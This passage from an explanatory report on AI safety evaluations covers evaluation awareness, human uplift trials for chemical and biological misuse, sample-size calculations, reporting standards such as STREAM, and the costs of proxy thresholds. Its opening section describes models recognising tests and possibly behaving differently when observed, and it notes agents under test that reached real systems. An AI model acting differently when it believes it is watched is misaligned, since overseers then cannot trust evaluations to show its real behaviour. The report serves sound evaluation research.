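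Making tests realistic is the best-supported approach so far, because the replayed conversations came close to real ones on all three of OpenAI's measures of awareness. Evaluators can also rewrite existing test prompts to sound more like real users, as *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* does. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do serious harm, so evaluators still have to invent situations that do.

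Test designers may not need to remove every clue that a model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users also set a task that looks like a test, the model will be just as suspicious in real use, so the test result may still be a fair prediction. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

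Keeping information about tests out of training is less well studied. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations may make models behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, but the effects on behaviour have varied in size and direction between models. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warns that fixes may hide awareness instead of reducing it. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, which would help them look for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* asks policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable and to strengthen safeguards after release, which would still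 be useful if a test had been misleading.

Realistic tests of agents can harm people outside the test, because they often require working tools and network connections. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real computer systems, so evaluators can't assume that a test environment is closed or that an agent's actions in it will harm no one.

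## Which study designs and reports would predict better?

Researchers who run trials with human participants have suggested ways to bring their results closer to real use. Paskov and colleagues collected these suggestions in July and August 2025 by interviewing 16 of the 53 researchers they had approached. For commercial or security reasons, the interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the advice comes mainly from outside the firms that make release decisions.

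### What practitioners recommend

Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties into nine groups and match them with possible remedies. The table gives the main ones.

| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Tasks are unrealistic or cover only some routes | Shared libraries of tasks, with results for each step |
| Studies differ in what the control group may use | Standard control conditions for each setting |
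| The relevant people won't take part or cost too much | Phased product launches, used as natural experiments |
| Participants differ in AI literacy | Screening, training, or randomising within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Fixed versions that stay available throughout |
| Control participants secretly use AI or copy those who have it | Separate groups, restricted computers, an amnesty for people who admit it |
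| Participants' expectations of AI affect their work | Raters who don't know who used AI |
| Reports leave out methods | Fuller reports for vetted readers |
| Results soon go out of date | Common tasks and baselines that make studies comparable |

Researchers have already tried some of these ideas. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues trained all participants to use language models, and the scientists who tested the samples didn't know which participants had used the models. Anthropic has shown METR evidence that the public hasn't seen, a form of fuller reporting for vetted readers. Interviewees also suggest piloting trials on AI agents that play the participants. This could reveal confusing instructions cheaply, but the simulated patients in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to real ones.

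Keeping the model version fixed is harder because researchers depend on the provider. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, found that a model had started refusing requests more often and that the earlier version was no longer available. Fixing the version isn't always desirable either. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 late in their trial. A real novice might also have switched to it, but the addition means that their result describes a changing set of models.

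Standard controls, shared task libraries and phased launches remain mostly proposals. One interviewee considers phased launches underused and fairly cheap, since companies often release products in stages anyway. They could improve predictive validity more than the other remedies because they measure real use. The company in the email example could release its chatbot in ten randomly chosen countries a month before ten others, then compare how much fraud originates in each group. The comparison would fail if fraudsters in the second group used another company's chatbot. It would also come too late to prevent harm in the first group, and it couldn't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

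Paskov and colleagues describe the remedies for AI-specific problems as early attempts and leave it to later work to test the benefits and drawbacks of each.

### People alone, AI alone, and both

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing the three conditions gives the uplift and shows whether people add anything to the model's answers or merely pass them on.

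Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, which is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. In the email trial, the chatbot would pass 45% of the time alone and 30% with students, so the synergy ratio is 30 / 45, or 0.67, even though the uplift ratio is 3.

An AI-only condition is easy to add to a written test but usually impossible in a laboratory trial, because a chatbot can't handle cells or liquids. Such a condition therefore suits planning, persuasion and cyber tasks best.

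Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to vary factors that might make a model more dangerous, such as user training, better tools or repeated practice. This would help predict what people could do with the model a year after release, but it is expensive. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself.

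### How many people does a trial need?

The number depends on how common success is without AI, how large an increase researchers want to detect, and how often they are willing to be wrong. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here the significance level sets z₁ and the power sets z₂. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of people without models completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so each group needs about 317 people. Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77. At their cost per participant, a trial of 634 people would cost about $7.9 million, though some costs wouldn't grow with the sample.

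Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power at the 5% significance level, to avoid missing a dangerous model. The trial guidelines instead set a 0.5% level for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could create bad precedents in a young field. The table shows how many people each group would need.

| Significance level and power | To detect a doubling (6.6% to 13.2%) | To detect a fivefold rise (6.6% to 33%) |
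|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 317 | 32 |
| 5% level, 95% power | 526 | 53 |
| 0.5% level, 80% power | 539 | 54 |
| 0.5% level, 95% power | 802 | 80 |

The size of effect a study is designed to detect matters far more than the choice between these rules. At this baseline, a study with 55 people in each group, the median size in the interviews, could just meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for detecting a fivefold increase, their example of a worrying uplift. It would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a doubling. A developer who designs a study to detect a fivefold increase should therefore explain why a threefold increase would be acceptable.

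If a trial found a doubling with p = 0.02, the result would be significant for Vaccaro and colleagues but only suggestive under the guidelines. The more lenient significance level makes more sense for a release decision, because a developer can lift a precaution if a later trial finds no effect. The stricter level suits general claims about how AI affects human performance.

### Getting more from each participant

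Measuring steps as well as the final outcome can reduce the sample a study needs, but testing a single step may not. Suppose a task has three independent steps, and people without AI complete each one 40.4% of the time, so they complete the whole task 6.6% of the time. If AI doubles the whole-task rate by helping equally at every step, the rate for each step rises only to 50.9%. Detecting that change on a single step would take about 349 people per group, compared with 317 for the whole task.

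Testing everyone on all three steps reduces the number of people needed. Hong and colleagues did this by supplying materials so that people who failed one task could attempt the next. With three independent results from each person, about 116 people per group would be enough. If results on different steps had a correlation of 0.3, because some people are generally better at the work, each group would need about 186. This design doesn't directly measure whether anyone can complete the whole sequence, and averaging across steps could hide a large effect on the one step that stops most people.

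Within-person comparisons need even fewer participants. Each person works both with and without AI, on two equally hard tasks, so differences in ability partly cancel out. Detecting the same doubling would take about 166 people in total, compared with 634 in separate groups, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results.

When each participant works both with and without AI, those who use AI first may do better afterwards because they remember what they learned from it, and the trial will then understate uplift. If everyone works without AI first, improvement from practice may look like uplift. Researchers can randomise the order, but participants can still carry knowledge from one task to the next. Testing everyone under both conditions would also lengthen an eight-week laboratory trial to sixteen weeks.

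A study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights combined both kinds of comparison (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with web search only, and another with a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts who didn't know which plans involved the model scored each plan four to six times.

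Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its range and the rise was statistically significant in both comparisons, one for new plans and one for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. In at least one field, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans, so a trial with only one of the comparisons could have misled readers.

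The second-day comparison had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day. Requiring both comparisons to agree guards against crediting the model with that improvement, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, especially as the researchers applied the strict Bonferroni correction. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept more false positives in order to miss fewer real effects. The study also had no AI-only group.

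### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is safe, because a trial with low power, like the laboratory trial, can miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest effect they could accept. They claim that the effect is small only if the data rule out anything larger.

The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. A safety evaluator mainly needs the upper limit.

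In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the ratio extended to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. A trial with about 364 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if 6.6% of people succeeded with or without the model. Ruling out a modest uplift therefore takes at least as many participants as detecting one.

### Watching a few people closely

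Romero-Severson and colleagues favour "description over power". They don't need these calculations because they aren't testing for an effect. They say no objective rule can set the best size for such a study, though a larger one will catch more of the important interactions between people, AI and equipment.

If a model's advice causes a particular mistake for one user in five, the mistake will appear at least once in about 67% of studies with five users and 99% of studies with 20. If it affects one user in 50, those figures fall to about 10% and 33%. Small studies can therefore find common problems, but they will usually miss the rare user who gets exceptional results, and that user may matter most for misuse.

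Observers could change a study's result by helping, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend clear rules for when to step in, such as when there is a safety risk.

Large trials can include some of this work. Under the trial guidelines, researchers would keep chat logs and screen recordings, interview participants and ask some of them to think aloud. Using these records to explain the result could help researchers predict how a new model will change it, which they can't do from a success rate alone.

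### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

Developers can't run a large trial for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how uplift depends on benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits earlier results. Developers would put a new model's scores into the formula and run a human trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast crossed a set limit.

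Fitting the formula would take many comparable trials, which don't yet exist. With results from six models and six benchmarks, researchers could nearly always find weights that fit perfectly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift. The weights may also change as users gain practice. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a 25-point gap between two models shrank to 9 points or less when people used them.

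Benchmarks also have a maximum score, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* warns that models quickly reach it on public biology benchmarks. After that, the forecast would stop rising even if newer models helped people more. For now, the method could help developers decide which models to test first, provided they publish their forecasts before each trial, as OpenAI tried to do with its replayed conversations.

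### What evaluators should disclose

Better reports let readers judge how far to trust a test, though they don't make the test more predictive. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and research. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The trial guidelines contain 33 items and cover studies with human participants, on which STREAM gives only some preliminary advice.

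| | STREAM, for benchmarks | Guidelines, for randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The threat concerned, the number of questions, an example question | The AI tool, the setting, what the comparison group could use |
| Samples | Who set the human baseline and how developers recruited them | Target population, expertise, AI literacy, and everyone excluded |
| Scoring | Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | The same criteria for both groups, blinding, and agreement between raters |
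| Conclusions | Scores that would rule a danger in or out, and whether developers set them in advance | Size of the effect, its interval, and where it may not apply |

STREAM requires developers to explain how scores on a proxy task relate to the danger. In one of its invented examples, a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a score below that of human novices would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score would only justify further testing.

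Following either document doesn't guarantee a good study. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer can comply fully with STREAM by giving a complete account of a badly flawed test. The guidelines include a warning that nobody has yet piloted them or shown that they improve research.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, which would discourage many exaggerated claims. For the laboratory trial, the statement would be roughly that, among adults with little laboratory experience, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed the share completing three tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with web access alone. Claims about trained biologists, later models or dangerous viruses would need more evidence.

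### How fully do developers report?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They counted 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

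At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but no single test came close. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of the 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 that applied. All three reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Omitting such details can mislead readers about a model's ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. When the test's designers later used a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

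The developers published these reports before STREAM existed, so the audit doesn't measure compliance. It covers only three companies, which were among the most open, and it leaves out uplift trials. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports reviewers' complaints that developers don't adequately test external validity and that the developers' outside reviewers aren't truly independent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes fuller safety frameworks from five leading companies but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

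### What the remedies cost

Making a trial more realistic often makes its comparison less reliable. Over several months of ordinary work, people in the control group have more chances to use AI secretly. If a fifth of them did, and gained as much as the group with access, the trial that needed 317 people per group to detect a doubling would need about 528. Researchers can prevent this with a short, supervised task, but that is less realistic because real attackers work unsupervised and for longer.

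Careful trials are also slow, and models and users change in the meantime. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people confuse how well users do with AI now and how well they will do a few years after a model's release. Training participants and giving them better tools would make a trial more like the later situation, though nobody knows exactly which skills and tools users will have by then.

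Limited funding and difficulty recruiting participants restrict what researchers can do about either problem. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents named time, funding and access to participants as their main obstacles to human studies. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less than other respondents did, which may make funding harder to get. The sample came mainly from one conference, so these views may not be typical of the field.

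A full description of a biological test might help attackers by revealing which steps are hardest or how to get the most from a model. Under STREAM, developers may leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its confirmation. Readers then don't have to trust the developer alone, but they still have to trust the outside body, which is difficult if the developer chooses it, pays it or decides what it may say.

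### Is an imperfect test better than none?

Evaluators defend proxies partly by arguing that they have no alternative. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that experts can only estimate whether a written plan would work, but insist that nobody may carry out the plan to check. On this view, evaluators should improve their proxies and set thresholds cautious enough that doubtful results lead to safeguards. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about Anthropic's decision to apply stronger protections against biological misuse. The tests provided limited information, but Epoch AI considers the decision largely justified because they made the danger plausible.

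The strength of this defence depends on what a developer would do without the test. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 AI systems were dangerous, and the proxy missed two of them and flagged 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Suppose releasing a dangerous system does 20 times as much damage as restricting a harmless one. The table gives the total damage, counting each needless restriction as one unit, and includes a more cautious threshold that flags all 20 dangerous systems but also 50 harmless ones.

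| Policy | Dangerous systems released | Harmless systems restricted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Use the original threshold | 2 | 24 | 64 |
| Use the cautious threshold | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Both thresholds do better than having no test, and the cautious one does best even though it produces more false alarms. But if a release were 100 times as damaging as a needless restriction, the original threshold would result in 224 units of harm, and the developer would do better to restrict everything.

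The cautious threshold also works only if it catches the dangerous systems. If two of them could cause harm by a route the proxy doesn't cover, lowering the threshold wouldn't catch them. At the original cost ratio of 20, the policy would then cost 90, more than restricting every system. Evaluators who rely on a low threshold therefore also need evidence that their proxy covers the main routes to harm.
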